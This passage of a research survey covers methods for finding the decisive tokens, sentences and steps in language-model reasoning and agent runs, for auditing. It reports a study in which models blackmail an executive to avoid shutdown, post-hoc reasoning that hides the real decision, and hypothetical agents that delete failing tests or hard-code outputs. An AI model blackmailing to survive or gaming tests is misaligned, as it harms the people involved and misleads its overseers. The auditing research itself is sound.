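Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results, so most of the benefit of this training seems to come from a minority of tokens. This is indirect evidence about which tokens decide an answer, because Wang and colleagues did not replace individual tokens and observe the outcome. The largest model also wrote longer responses after training on the selected tokens (7,227 tokens on average, compared with 5,849), and the extra reasoning may explain part of its improvement.

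### Two readings of entropy

Low entropy marked the important states in Huang and colleagues' driving policies because training rewarded those policies for randomness. In a language model, high entropy marks the important tokens, because the model first learns to imitate human text, where most tokens have one natural continuation. After "hypoten", for example, the ending "use" is almost certain whether or not anything depends on it. Low entropy is therefore normal, and high entropy appears where the text could go several ways.

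Wang and colleagues offer much the same explanation, and they used no entropy bonus in their own training. They also point out that many conventional policies draw each action from a bell curve of fixed width. Such a policy has the same entropy in every state, so entropy can't be used to rank the states.

Either reading of entropy can fail. An auditor who looks for low entropy can miss a state with two good actions and one disastrous one, like state B in the earlier comparison of scores, because the agent splits its choices between the two good actions, which raises the entropy.

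High entropy in a language model may reflect only a choice of wording. If a model splits its probability evenly between "since" and "because", the entropy is 0.69 with natural logarithms. That is enough to put the token in the top fifth of Wang and colleagues' sample, although the answer is probably the same either way. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) warns about such connecting words and combines entropy with a measure of how much the nearby reasoning depends on each token. But this method first discards tokens with extremely low entropy, so it could discard a confident mistake. If a model writes a wrong digit with a probability of 99.95%, the entropy is below 0.01 and the token ranks in the bottom half, even though the digit may make the answer wrong.

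Researchers disagree about which tokens have high entropy. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) finds formula fragments such as "frac" and "sqrt" among them, while Wang and colleagues found parts of formulas among the low-entropy tokens. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews the literature and finds no consensus about what entropy measures. High entropy may mark a point where the reasoning could go in different directions, or a task that the model has not learned well. Low entropy may mark a step that later reasoning depends on.

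### Replacing a sentence

Sentences are easier to judge than tokens, and there are far fewer of them. Bogdan and colleagues measure the importance of a sentence S as follows:

1. Cut the text off just before S and let the model finish it 100 times. Each continuation begins with a replacement sentence, T.
2. Cut the text off just after S and let the model finish it 100 times.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations in which T differs in meaning from S. A separate model converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and T counts as different if its similarity to S is below the median for all such pairs.
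4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a))

P(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without S, and Q(a) is the share with S. Suppose that 90% of continuations with S end in one answer and 10% in another, and that without S the split is 50/50. The importance of S is then

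0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

A nat is the unit of a score computed with natural logarithms. A sentence that makes no difference scores 0. Swapping P and Q would give 0.37, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same order. A sentence that lowered the first answer from 50% to 10% would also score 0.51, so the score does not show whether S helped or hurt.

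Keeping only different replacements can greatly change the score. Suppose 60 of the 100 replacements merely rephrase S and lead to the 90/10 split, while the other 40 lead to a 50/50 split. If the auditor kept all 100, 74% would end in the first answer and the score would be only 0.10. Some sentences have few real alternatives, though, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when, for example, fewer than ten different replacements remain.

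They applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They chose ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt, including those in which it went back to an earlier step, scored highest. Sentences in which it recalled a fact or did a calculation scored lower, although calculations were the most common type. The pattern was similar for a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same problems. Ten problems are a small basis for a general rule, and the selection left out problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solved.

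An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. By that measure, calculations are the most important type of sentence. One of the ten problems shows why the two methods disagree. It asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model's early reasoning led toward 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. In sentence 13 it started converting the number to decimal instead, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Stopping the model right after sentence 13 hides this effect because the model has not done the conversion yet.

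Resampling can also link one sentence to another. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points. An auditor who finds a bad calculation could use such links to trace it back to the plan that led to it. However, these links include indirect effects. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises resampling as computationally demanding and not local enough, and instead estimates how each part of the reasoning affected the particular sentences the model went on to write.

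The ranking of sentence types may not carry over to other models and units. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, divide the text at blank lines instead of full stops, and they keep every replacement. Their score is the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The return is 1 if the final answer matches the original and 0 if it doesn't. In the example with 60 rephrasings, the advantage of S would be 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changes the chance of the answer by more than 0.10, and few steps meet this criterion.

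In their experiments with a small Qwen model that reasoned at length, calculations and expressions of doubt were most often consequential in correct responses. In incorrect responses, statements of the final answer were most often consequential, although this type had scored lowest in Bogdan and colleagues' study. An auditor therefore can't rely on a rule such as "check the plans first".

Even sentences of the same type can differ greatly in how much they affect the answer. In one geometry solution, the model checked its work twice, in almost the same words. The first check, of the problem setup, changed nothing. The second, of a point's coordinates, uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

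### Ideas that come back

Replacing a sentence underrates it if the model writes the same idea a few lines later, much as the hospital robot's lift button made up for a missing radio call. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore measure the *resilience* of a sentence, which is the number of rounds of resampling that its idea survives:

1. Resample the text from the sentence onwards.
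2. Find the new sentence that is closest to the original in meaning.
3. If it is close enough, add one to the count, move to that sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when there is no close match, or after a maximum number of rounds.

Their revised score, *counterfactual++ importance*, uses only the continuations in which the idea never returns:

importance++(S) = D(answers when neither T nor any later sentence resembles S ‖ answers with S)

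Suppose a model makes a threat in 90% of the continuations that include a certain sentence. The auditor generates 100 new continuations, replacing the sentence once in each. In 80 of them, the model expresses the same idea again later, and 90% of those end in a threat. In the other 20, the idea doesn't reappear, and 30% end in a threat. Across all 100, 78% end in a threat, and comparing this with the original 90% gives the sentence an importance of 0.06. The revised score uses only the 20 continuations without the idea, so it compares 30% with 90% and comes to 1.03.

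Macar and colleagues tested this on a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They collected 20 blackmail responses from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times. With the original score, all sentence types seemed about equally important. With the revised score, plans stood out, such as threatening to expose the affair. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", fell to between 0.001 and 0.003. With two possible outcomes, 0.003 is roughly the difference between 50% and 54%. These statements were also the least resilient, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

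A reader looking for the cause of the blackmail would probably have picked the statements about survival. Macar and colleagues caution that their result doesn't settle whether self-preservation influences the models, because a motive could act without appearing in the text. Plans may also score high partly because of how the score is defined. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever made the model drop the plan.

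The replacement should also be something the model might have written. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, which barely changed the rate of blackmail. Similar sentences that the model itself generated at the same point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An auditor who tested only handwritten replacements would have concluded that the reasoning at those points hardly mattered. In maths problems, however, the model ignored its own replacements more often (32%) than the handwritten ones (9%).

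Some influences have no single decisive sentence. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They took 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied the first few sentences of each into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. If 30 sentences each raise the probability of an answer by one percentage point, 100 continuations per sentence are too few to detect any one sentence's effect, because an estimate near 50% has a standard error of five points.

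### Answers that come before the reasoning

Ranking sentences assumes that the model decides in the text, but it may sometimes decide earlier. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity just before it began to reason. They tested five small models on yes-or-no questions. On three of the four tasks, the probes' AUROC was above 0.9 for every model, with one exception. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

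Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same for tool calls. Before two models had written any reasoning, a probe could predict with an AUROC above 0.9 whether they would call a tool. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards or away from a call, up to 79% of the decisions flipped, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. For example, one model was asked to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool was a volume control. Normally it explained that it couldn't play the song. After the push, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

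An answer can change even after it becomes predictable, just as the hospital robot can change course after an observer predicts that it will turn left at the stairs. Cox and colleagues found that the reasoning text can override a language model's early answer. Deleting the reasoning rarely changed the answers, but on questions about anachronisms, inserting misleading reasoning reversed more than half of them in every model.

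How early the answer is available also depends on the question's difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On general-knowledge questions, probes could often predict the final answer well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became clear from its internal activity and from its text at about the same rate. Moments of doubt or sudden insight seem mostly genuine. On the general-knowledge questions, they made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident of DeepSeek-R1's answer throughout and 4.5% otherwise.

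Du and colleagues' results suggest that the text of a response matters more when the answer is wrong. When their smallest model reasoned at length, 61% of its responses were more likely than not, at every step, to end in the correct answer. Only 12% of its incorrect responses were more likely than not, at every step, to end in the wrong answer, and the figure was between 1% and 3% for models that did not reason at length. Most wrong answers were therefore decided during the response, where an auditor might find the cause.

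An auditor can check this for a particular answer by giving the model the same prompt 20 times. If nearly all the answers match the recorded one, the sentences can't have made that answer much more likely, and the auditor should look at the prompt instead.

### The cost of resampling

Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens, or $2, to analyse a single GPT-3.5 response. Reasoning models write much longer responses. Finishing one of Bogdan and colleagues' solutions 100 times from each of its 144 sentences takes roughly 30 million tokens, assuming that half of the text is still to be written on average. One set of continuations per sentence is enough, because those that follow one sentence also serve as the continuations without the next. Finishing the solution 100 times from each of its 4,208 tokens would take nearly 900 million.

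Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the amount of computation it needs, and they consider it better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. Boppana and colleagues think it can take too much computation for very large models or very long reasoning. Du and colleagues used only 50 continuations per step and still had to leave out the longest 19% of responses from the model that reasoned at length.

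Using fewer continuations makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tests 144 sentences separately and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, about seven will seem important even if none are. Du and colleagues reduce this problem by looking for points where the probability of the answer moves to a new level and stays there, which lets them combine data from neighbouring steps.

An auditor could also start by cutting at every tenth sentence and then examine only the stretch where the answer changes most. This would take about 23 cuts instead of 144, but it would miss a mistake and its correction if both fell between two of the first cuts.

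When there are many similar responses, an auditor can spread the resampling across them. Macar and colleagues did this with a model that decided whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 responses for each version of a CV, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. For one applicant, remarks that he was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. For another, reminders that the question was only whether to interview him raised it by 7.5 points. The method gives an average effect for each kind of sentence, so an auditor can use it to decide which remarks to look for, but not to measure how much a remark mattered in any one response.

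## Finding the decisive step in a language-model agent's run

A language-model agent works in steps, each consisting of some reasoning, one action such as a tool call, and the observation that follows. Many papers offer a way to find "the critical step" of a run, but the phrase can mean the first wrong step, a step where a different action would have changed the outcome, or a step that the final result depends on.

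Suppose an agent has to find out how many people live in each square kilometre of a certain town:

1. It opens a page about a town of the same name in another country.
2. It notices this, opens the right page and finds a population of 12,000.
3. It finds an area of 40 square miles and writes it down as 40 square kilometres.
4. It divides 12,000 by 40 and answers 300. The right answer is about 116.

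A different action at step 3 would have changed the answer. Step 1 is the first wrong step, but the agent recovers from it, so a better choice there would have made no difference to the answer. At step 2, the agent reaches the right page, which supplies the population figure that the answer depends on. An auditor who wants to correct the answer should look at step 3, while one who wants to check its sources should look at step 2 as well.

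### Attributing a failure to a step

Failure attribution means working out which step caused a run to fail and, if several agents work together, which agent took that step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the task in its current form in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They call an error decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adapt. This rules out step 1 in the example. More than one step can pass the test, since the agent could still have noticed the wrong unit at step 4. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the same convention.

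Three experts produced the labels by reading the logs and judging which mistake had been decisive. They did not replace any actions, although the definition involves doing so. The benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. Automatically generated teams of agents produced 126 of them, with at most ten steps each, and a hand-made team produced the other 58, with up to 130 steps each. The experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

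Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of doing the task with GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of runs, but the highest accuracy for the exact step was 14.2%. On the generated runs, reading the whole log at once found the right step less often than random guessing would. Agents are easier to identify because each one may act many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a prediction can name the wrong step and still name the right agent.

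A later step can look wrong only because it relies on an earlier mistake. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, therefore have a language model trace how the steps depend on each other:

1. Using the task, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final answer, the model describes how the work should have gone. It does not see the steps yet, because a failed run can be perfectly coherent after its first mistake.
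2. It summarises the run at several levels of detail and lists suspicious steps.
3. It labels the relation between pairs of these steps. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, ignore it, correct it or introduce a new error, and some steps lead nowhere.
4. It drops steps whose effects never reach the final answer and keeps the three strongest candidates.
5. For each candidate, it judges whether the step introduced the error and whether correcting it would have produced the right answer. It picks the earliest that qualifies.
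6. It compares this step with its neighbours, up to two steps away on either side, and switches if one of them seems more likely.

In the town example, step 2 corrects step 1, so FALAT should drop step 1. Step 4 builds on step 3, so the blame should move back to step 3.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also traces dependencies, but it gives the model that makes the final choice a map of how each suspected error spread. Removing the links from this map while keeping the same candidate steps lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 40.2%. The table compares both methods with simply asking a recent model to read the whole log.

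| Method and model | Runs | Right agent | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 | 126 generated | 68.0% | 46.0% | – | – | – |
| FALAT, DeepSeek V3.2 | 58 hand-made | 73.0% | 29.1% | 32.5% | 40.0% | 49.1% |
| Whole log, GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% | – |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% | – |

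FALAT's two best results average 40.7% exact-step accuracy over all 184 runs, below DeFA's 52.7%, though the two papers used different models. With MiniMax 2.5, FALAT came within five steps of the labelled step in 53.4% of the hand-made runs. The auditor still has to read up to 11 steps, and in nearly half of those runs the labelled step is not among them.

The advantage of the elaborate methods depends on how exact the answer has to be. DeFA beats a plain reading of the log by 35 percentage points at finding the exact step, but by only three points at getting within three steps of it. The plain reading often picks a neighbouring step, perhaps partly because models miscount. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-made runs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and adding the annotators' guidelines to the prompt. An auditor who reads a few steps on either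 side anyway may gain little from DeFA. However, a step and the three on either side of it make up most of a ten-step run, so the results within three steps make both methods look better than they would on long runs. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, where an auditor most needs help, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

Some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the runs and found the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. In nine of the uncertain runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, one agent told another to click a control that didn't exist, and the other clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*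 (2026) avoids step labels because they take a lot of work and are often ambiguous.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, has more reliable labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed. In a sample of 300, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of runs, but a plain reading of the log still found it in 69.7%. A single inserted error is probably easier to find than the cause of a natural failure, where several things may have gone wrong, so results on real runs are likely to be closer to those on the original benchmark.

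### Trying another action

A reader of a log can see that a mistake came before a failure, but not whether it caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who blames a step should change it, rerun the agent from that point and see whether the outcome changes.

Ma and colleagues do this by guessing the faulty step in each attempt, editing the plan or instruction there and letting the agents continue. This turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. The reruns confirmed or refuted only 30% to 60% of the guesses. In some runs, several different edits each repaired the failure, so there was no single decisive step. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses similar interventions to score every step's responsibility. Pakhomov and Nijkamp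 note that *CausalFlow* predicts the result when the later steps cannot be run again.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, look for steps where another action leads to success and use them for training. They worked with a small search agent:

1. Collect runs in which the agent failed.
2. At each step, have a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, propose five other actions.
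3. Have Claude score all the actions from 0 to 1. Keep the step as a candidate if the agent's own action scores low (the threshold is 0.45) and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. Take each high-scoring alternative and let the original agent finish the run from there.
5. If the run now succeeds, train the agent to prefer the alternative to its original action.

The agent's score on 103 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, rose from 35.9% to 49.5%, and its score on 100 harder search tasks rose from 23% to 29%. Training on the candidates without checking that they led to success raised the GAIA score only to 43.6%, which suggests that the reruns removed many steps that merely looked important.

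Li and colleagues report that their method needs training on only 16% of steps. This figure may be the share of candidates that passed their check, since 671 of 4,126 action pairs, also 16%, remained after it. If so, the share of all steps that are critical is probably smaller. The scores also filtered out many useful alternatives. When Li and colleagues skipped the scoring and relied on reruns alone, they found 1,967 successful pairs, nearly three times as many. The agent learned about as much from the smaller set, but an auditor who used the same filter could miss most of the steps where another action would have worked.

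One successful rerun is also weak evidence that a step was decisive. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of success from a certain point, whatever it does there. If we rerun the agent once with each of five alternatives, there is a 67% chance that at least one run succeeds, and we would count the step as critical even though the choice made no difference.

A more reliable method estimates the chance of success before and after each step. For a run of 50 steps with ten continuations at each point, this takes about 500 further runs, most of them starting partway through. As with sentences, one set of continuations per point is enough. If the estimated chance falls from p₁ = 0.8 to p₂ = 0.2, the standard error of the fall is

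√(p₁(1 − p₁)/10 + p₂(1 − p₂)/10) = √(0.016 + 0.016) ≈ 0.18

The fall of 0.6 is therefore clear, but its true size could be from about 0.25 to 0.95. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 would have a standard error of 0.22, which is larger than the fall of 0.2. Reducing the standard error of the first fall to 0.05 would take 128 continuations at each point, or about 6,400 runs.

Failure attribution can make this practical. If a method such as DeFA narrows the search to seven neighbouring steps, the same 500 runs allow about 60 continuations at each of the eight points before, between and after those steps. This reduces the standard error for the large fall to 0.07. However, the auditor would learn nothing about the other 43 steps, and the method may have selected the wrong steps.

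### Returning to the same moment

These tests assume that a rerun starts from the same situation the agent was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in a simulated task where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times and continued with a fixed rule instead of a language model. The five copies of each state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. When the researchers restored that position too, every copy matched the original run.

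The differences never changed the final grade, and the experiment does not show how a language model would have reacted to them. Even so, an auditor should compare a restored run with the original, because comparing the restored copies with each other would not have revealed the differences.

Another problem is that editing a mistake out of the log doesn't undo its effects on the agent's surroundings. If an agent deletes a file at step 10 and the auditor removes the deletion from the log without restoring the file, the agent continues from a situation that could not have occurred. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that measuring the mistake's full effect requires going back to before it happened, or changing the log and the surroundings together.

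An auditor cannot undo a payment or an email to a customer and rerun the agent from that point. The auditor can rerun the agent in a copy of its environment with a simulated mail server, but then someone has to invent the customer's reply. The auditor therefore has to judge such steps mostly by the kind of action and the log, even though errors in these steps often do the most harm.

Irreversible actions also affect which step is worth checking while the agent is still working. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) examines the point at which a failure became inevitable, which can be well after the first mistake. If an agent enters the wrong amount in a payment form at step 10 and submits the form at step 14, the decisive error is at step 10 under Zhang and colleagues' definition. But a person who checks only step 14, just before the agent submits the form, can still prevent the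 loss. An auditor can identify step 14 in advance because it is a payment, but can't tell that step 10 is unusual without checking the amount.

### Tracing the evidence for an answer

When a search agent gives an answer, an auditor may want to know which steps support it, whether or not any of them was a mistake. Mo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, label these steps by working backward from the final answer. At each step, a large language model sees the question, the answer, the step itself, the agent's next thought and the later steps it has already kept. It keeps the step if two conditions hold:

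- The step returned evidence for the answer, or something specific that led directly to evidence, such as a web address.
- No later step that it has already kept contains the same evidence more directly or more completely.

The rules exclude failed searches, steps that only helped the agent plan, and steps that only ruled out a wrong answer. In the town example, the chain would leave out step 1 and keep step 2, which found the population, and step 3, which found the area.

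Working backward gives the model a smaller question at each step than picking out the whole chain at once. Mo and colleagues tested this on questions whose evidence documents were known. The backward method found all of these documents in 80.3% of runs, compared with 72.9% when the same model read the whole run in one go. About 98% of the steps it kept contained at least one of these documents. Because the method needs a separate call to the model for every step, the researchers trained a smaller model to label a whole run at once, and it did about as well.

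In successful runs by an ordinary search agent, the smaller model kept 34% of steps on one set of questions and 42% on another. Rewarding the agent for a higher share of kept steps shortened its runs by 15% and 33%, with almost no change in accuracy.

Mo and colleagues also checked whether the agent could do without the other steps. They removed the final answer from 100 runs and let the agent continue with only some of its earlier steps. It answered 35% of questions correctly with all the steps, 33% with only the evidence steps and 27% with only the rest. The six-point gap between the last two could easily be chance on 100 questions, and the agent could search again for whatever was missing. It needed about 8 steps in total with the evidence steps and nearly 12 with the others, which is better evidence that the steps labelled as evidence were more useful.

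A short chain of evidence is useful for checking facts. In the town example, an auditor who compared steps 2 and 3 with their web pages would find the wrong unit. But the chain leaves out any second source that confirmed the first and any searches that ruled out other answers, so an auditor cannot tell from it how careful the agent was. It also leaves out side effects. If a search agent deleted a user's file along the way, the deletion would not appear in the chain because it would not support the answer. Mo and colleagues tested the labels against known documents only in runs with correct answers, but an auditor would often need the labels for answers that may be wrong.

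### Predicting the outcome partway through

An auditor who cannot afford hundreds of reruns might instead estimate the chance of success from the steps so far. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, do this by comparing a run with earlier runs of the same task. They convert each action and observation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small network combines these into a single point for the run. The network has learned to place runs that succeed near each other and away from runs that fail. If d₁ is the distance from a new run to the average successful run, and d₀ the distance to the average failed one, then

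P(success) = exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₀))

With invented distances of 1 and 3, the predicted chance of success is 88%.

One version of the method makes a prediction during a run only if its confidence reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it made an early prediction for 45% of runs on a customer-service benchmark, and 84% of those predictions were right. On a benchmark for using software tools, it made early predictions for 37% of runs, and 90% of them were right. On a medical benchmark, it did little better than chance at any threshold.

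The method needs labelled runs of the same task, including successes and failures. Gill and colleagues left out tasks that an agent always passed or always failed. The method suits training, where an agent attempts each task many times, and Gill and colleagues used its predictions to end training runs early. A company that audits an agent's work for its customers may never see the same task twice.

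A sudden drop in the predicted chance of success might help an auditor decide where to look, but Gill and colleagues did not test this. The drop could come several steps after the mistake, when the mistake's consequences appear. An agent's apology to a customer might predict failure very well without having caused it. The town example might show no drop at all, because nothing in the run looks unusual.

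### Successful runs with unacceptable steps

All the methods that start from the outcome can miss a run that succeeds in the wrong way. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests, and at step 12 it deletes the one test that fails. The run counts as a success, so by Zhang and colleagues' definition it has no decisive error. Li and colleagues would not examine it, because they collect only failed runs. Gill and colleagues' predictor would probably classify it as a success, and a confident prediction could lead an auditor to skip it.

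Training on critical steps could make this worse. If the agent originally tried to repair the program and failed, and the alternative action is to delete the test, the rerun succeeds. The method would then teach the agent to prefer the deletion, unless the scoring model rated it poorly.

Less dramatic problems also occur in runs that end well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an earlier study of 150 multi-agent runs, which found that agents often failed to check their work properly even when the result was correct. An auditor who looks only at failures would miss these lapses, although they might cause a failure on the next task.

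The auditor can solve part of the problem by changing what counts as success. If a run passes only when the program works and every original test remains, the run with the deleted test fails, and trying another action at step 12 shows that this step broke the rule. But the agent could also leave the test in place and write a program that recognises the test's input and returns the expected output. That run would also pass unless the auditor checks the program with other inputs.

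## Whether cheap scores find the steps that matter

Measuring the effect of every step in a 50-step run takes about 500 further runs, so an auditor can do it for only a few runs. For large models, most auditing will have to rely on scores that need almost no extra computation. Generating the text already provides the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens, along with their entropy. *P(True)* takes one extra pass, in which the auditor asks the model whether its last action was correct and reads off the probability of the answer "true". For the two agents that Li and colleagues studied in *From Uncertainty to Action*, this pass added about 35 tokens per step if the server still held the earlier context in memory, and roughly doubled the number of tokens if it did not. The agent can also state how confident it is, which works even when a company keeps the token probabilities private.

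A score that is easy to compute could help an auditor choose which runs to read, or which steps to read within a run, but the evidence is much better for choosing runs.

### Finding the runs that failed

Li and colleagues combined 14 uncertainty scores over each completed run to detect failing runs. They achieved an AUROC of up to 0.73 for one agent and up to 0.71 for the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

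When a score is taken makes a large difference. *Last Step Matters* tested five models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on hard search and knowledge questions. The agents stated their confidence at every step. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run, but halfway through, neither it nor any of the token-based scores averaged above 0.60.

The likely reason is that agents often change direction. On one set of search questions, 87% of runs contained an explicit change, such as a remark about trying another approach, and the average run had 8.5. Confidence at step 10 may therefore refer to a line of search that the agent gives up at step 12. The correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 before the last change and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it. On programming tasks, where agents changed direction less often,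 confidence at the halfway point had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78.

An auditor who reads finished runs can use the model's final confidence. About 62% of the runs failed. When the researchers flagged runs with a final confidence below 80%, an average of 95% of the flagged runs had failed, and these made up 46% of all failures. The models were badly overconfident, but this doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the runs are ranked.

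Results for some of the leading models of early 2026 are worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second agent built on the same model then estimated each attempt's chance of success. The average estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex's finished work was 73%, but only 35% of its attempts succeeded. The estimates had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58 for finished work and between 0.49 and 0.64 partway through.

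Falling confidence did not predict failure either. Claude's estimates fell during 97% of its runs, and slightly more in those that succeeded. Asking the second agent to look for bugs raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, but did not improve it for GPT-5.2-Codex. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. The agents in *Last Step Matters* did better, perhaps partly because they rated their own work after seeing the output of their commands, while the second agents could read the code but not run it.

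### Finding the step to correct

To find out which steps matter, Li and colleagues tried correcting the agent at nearly all of them. They used three sets of tasks: operating simulated phone apps by writing code (AppWorld), doing household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld) and buying products in a simulated shop (WebShop). Two open-weight agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, each attempted 932 tasks, which gave 1,864 runs. The experiment worked as follows:

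1. Record a run and its score.
2. Return to one step, insert a message after it and let the agent finish.
3. Repeat this for every step except the last, with each of four kinds of message.
4. Subtract the original score from each new score to get the benefit of the correction.

The first kind of message was the agent's own reflection on what it still had to do. The second came from a critic that could inspect a copy of the environment. The third was a next action chosen by a stronger model. The fourth, memory-based guidance, was advice drawn from notes on the agent's past failures. There were about 82,000 continuations in total, or 44 per run.

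Corrections often did harm. A successful run cannot improve, and on AppWorld, a correction at a random step in one lowered the score by up to 0.14 on average for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen.

Li and colleagues then asked whether the scores that detect failing runs also find the steps where a correction helps. These are different tasks. Suppose a failing run has four steps and a correction helps only at step 3.

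| | Failing run, steps 1 to 4 | Successful run, steps 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score X | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Score Y | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

The average of score X separates the two runs perfectly, but X is the same at every step within a run, so it cannot show which step to audit. Score Y points to step 3, but its average is 0.3 in both runs, so that average cannot separate them.

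The 14 real scores on AppWorld showed a similar pattern. The rank correlation between how well they detected failing runs and how well they located helpful steps was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen, where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and −1 means they are reversed. With only 14 scores, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so it is safer to call the two abilities unrelated than opposed. But even if they are unrelated, an auditor who picks the score that best detects failures can't expect it to be better than the others at choosing steps.

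P(True) was one of the weakest detectors of failing runs for Gemma, and for Qwen it did slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44. Yet it was the score most consistently related to where corrections helped, though the relation was weak. When Li and colleagues ranked the steps of each failing run by P(True) and by the benefit of memory-based guidance, the median correlation between the two rankings was only +0.15. Every one of the 14 scores had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the failing runs. Still, the step that P(True) ranked first was the best one to correct more often than a random step was, for both agents and all four kinds of message.

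The more basic problem with stated confidence is that Gemma gave a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps, so the score cannot rank those steps against each other.

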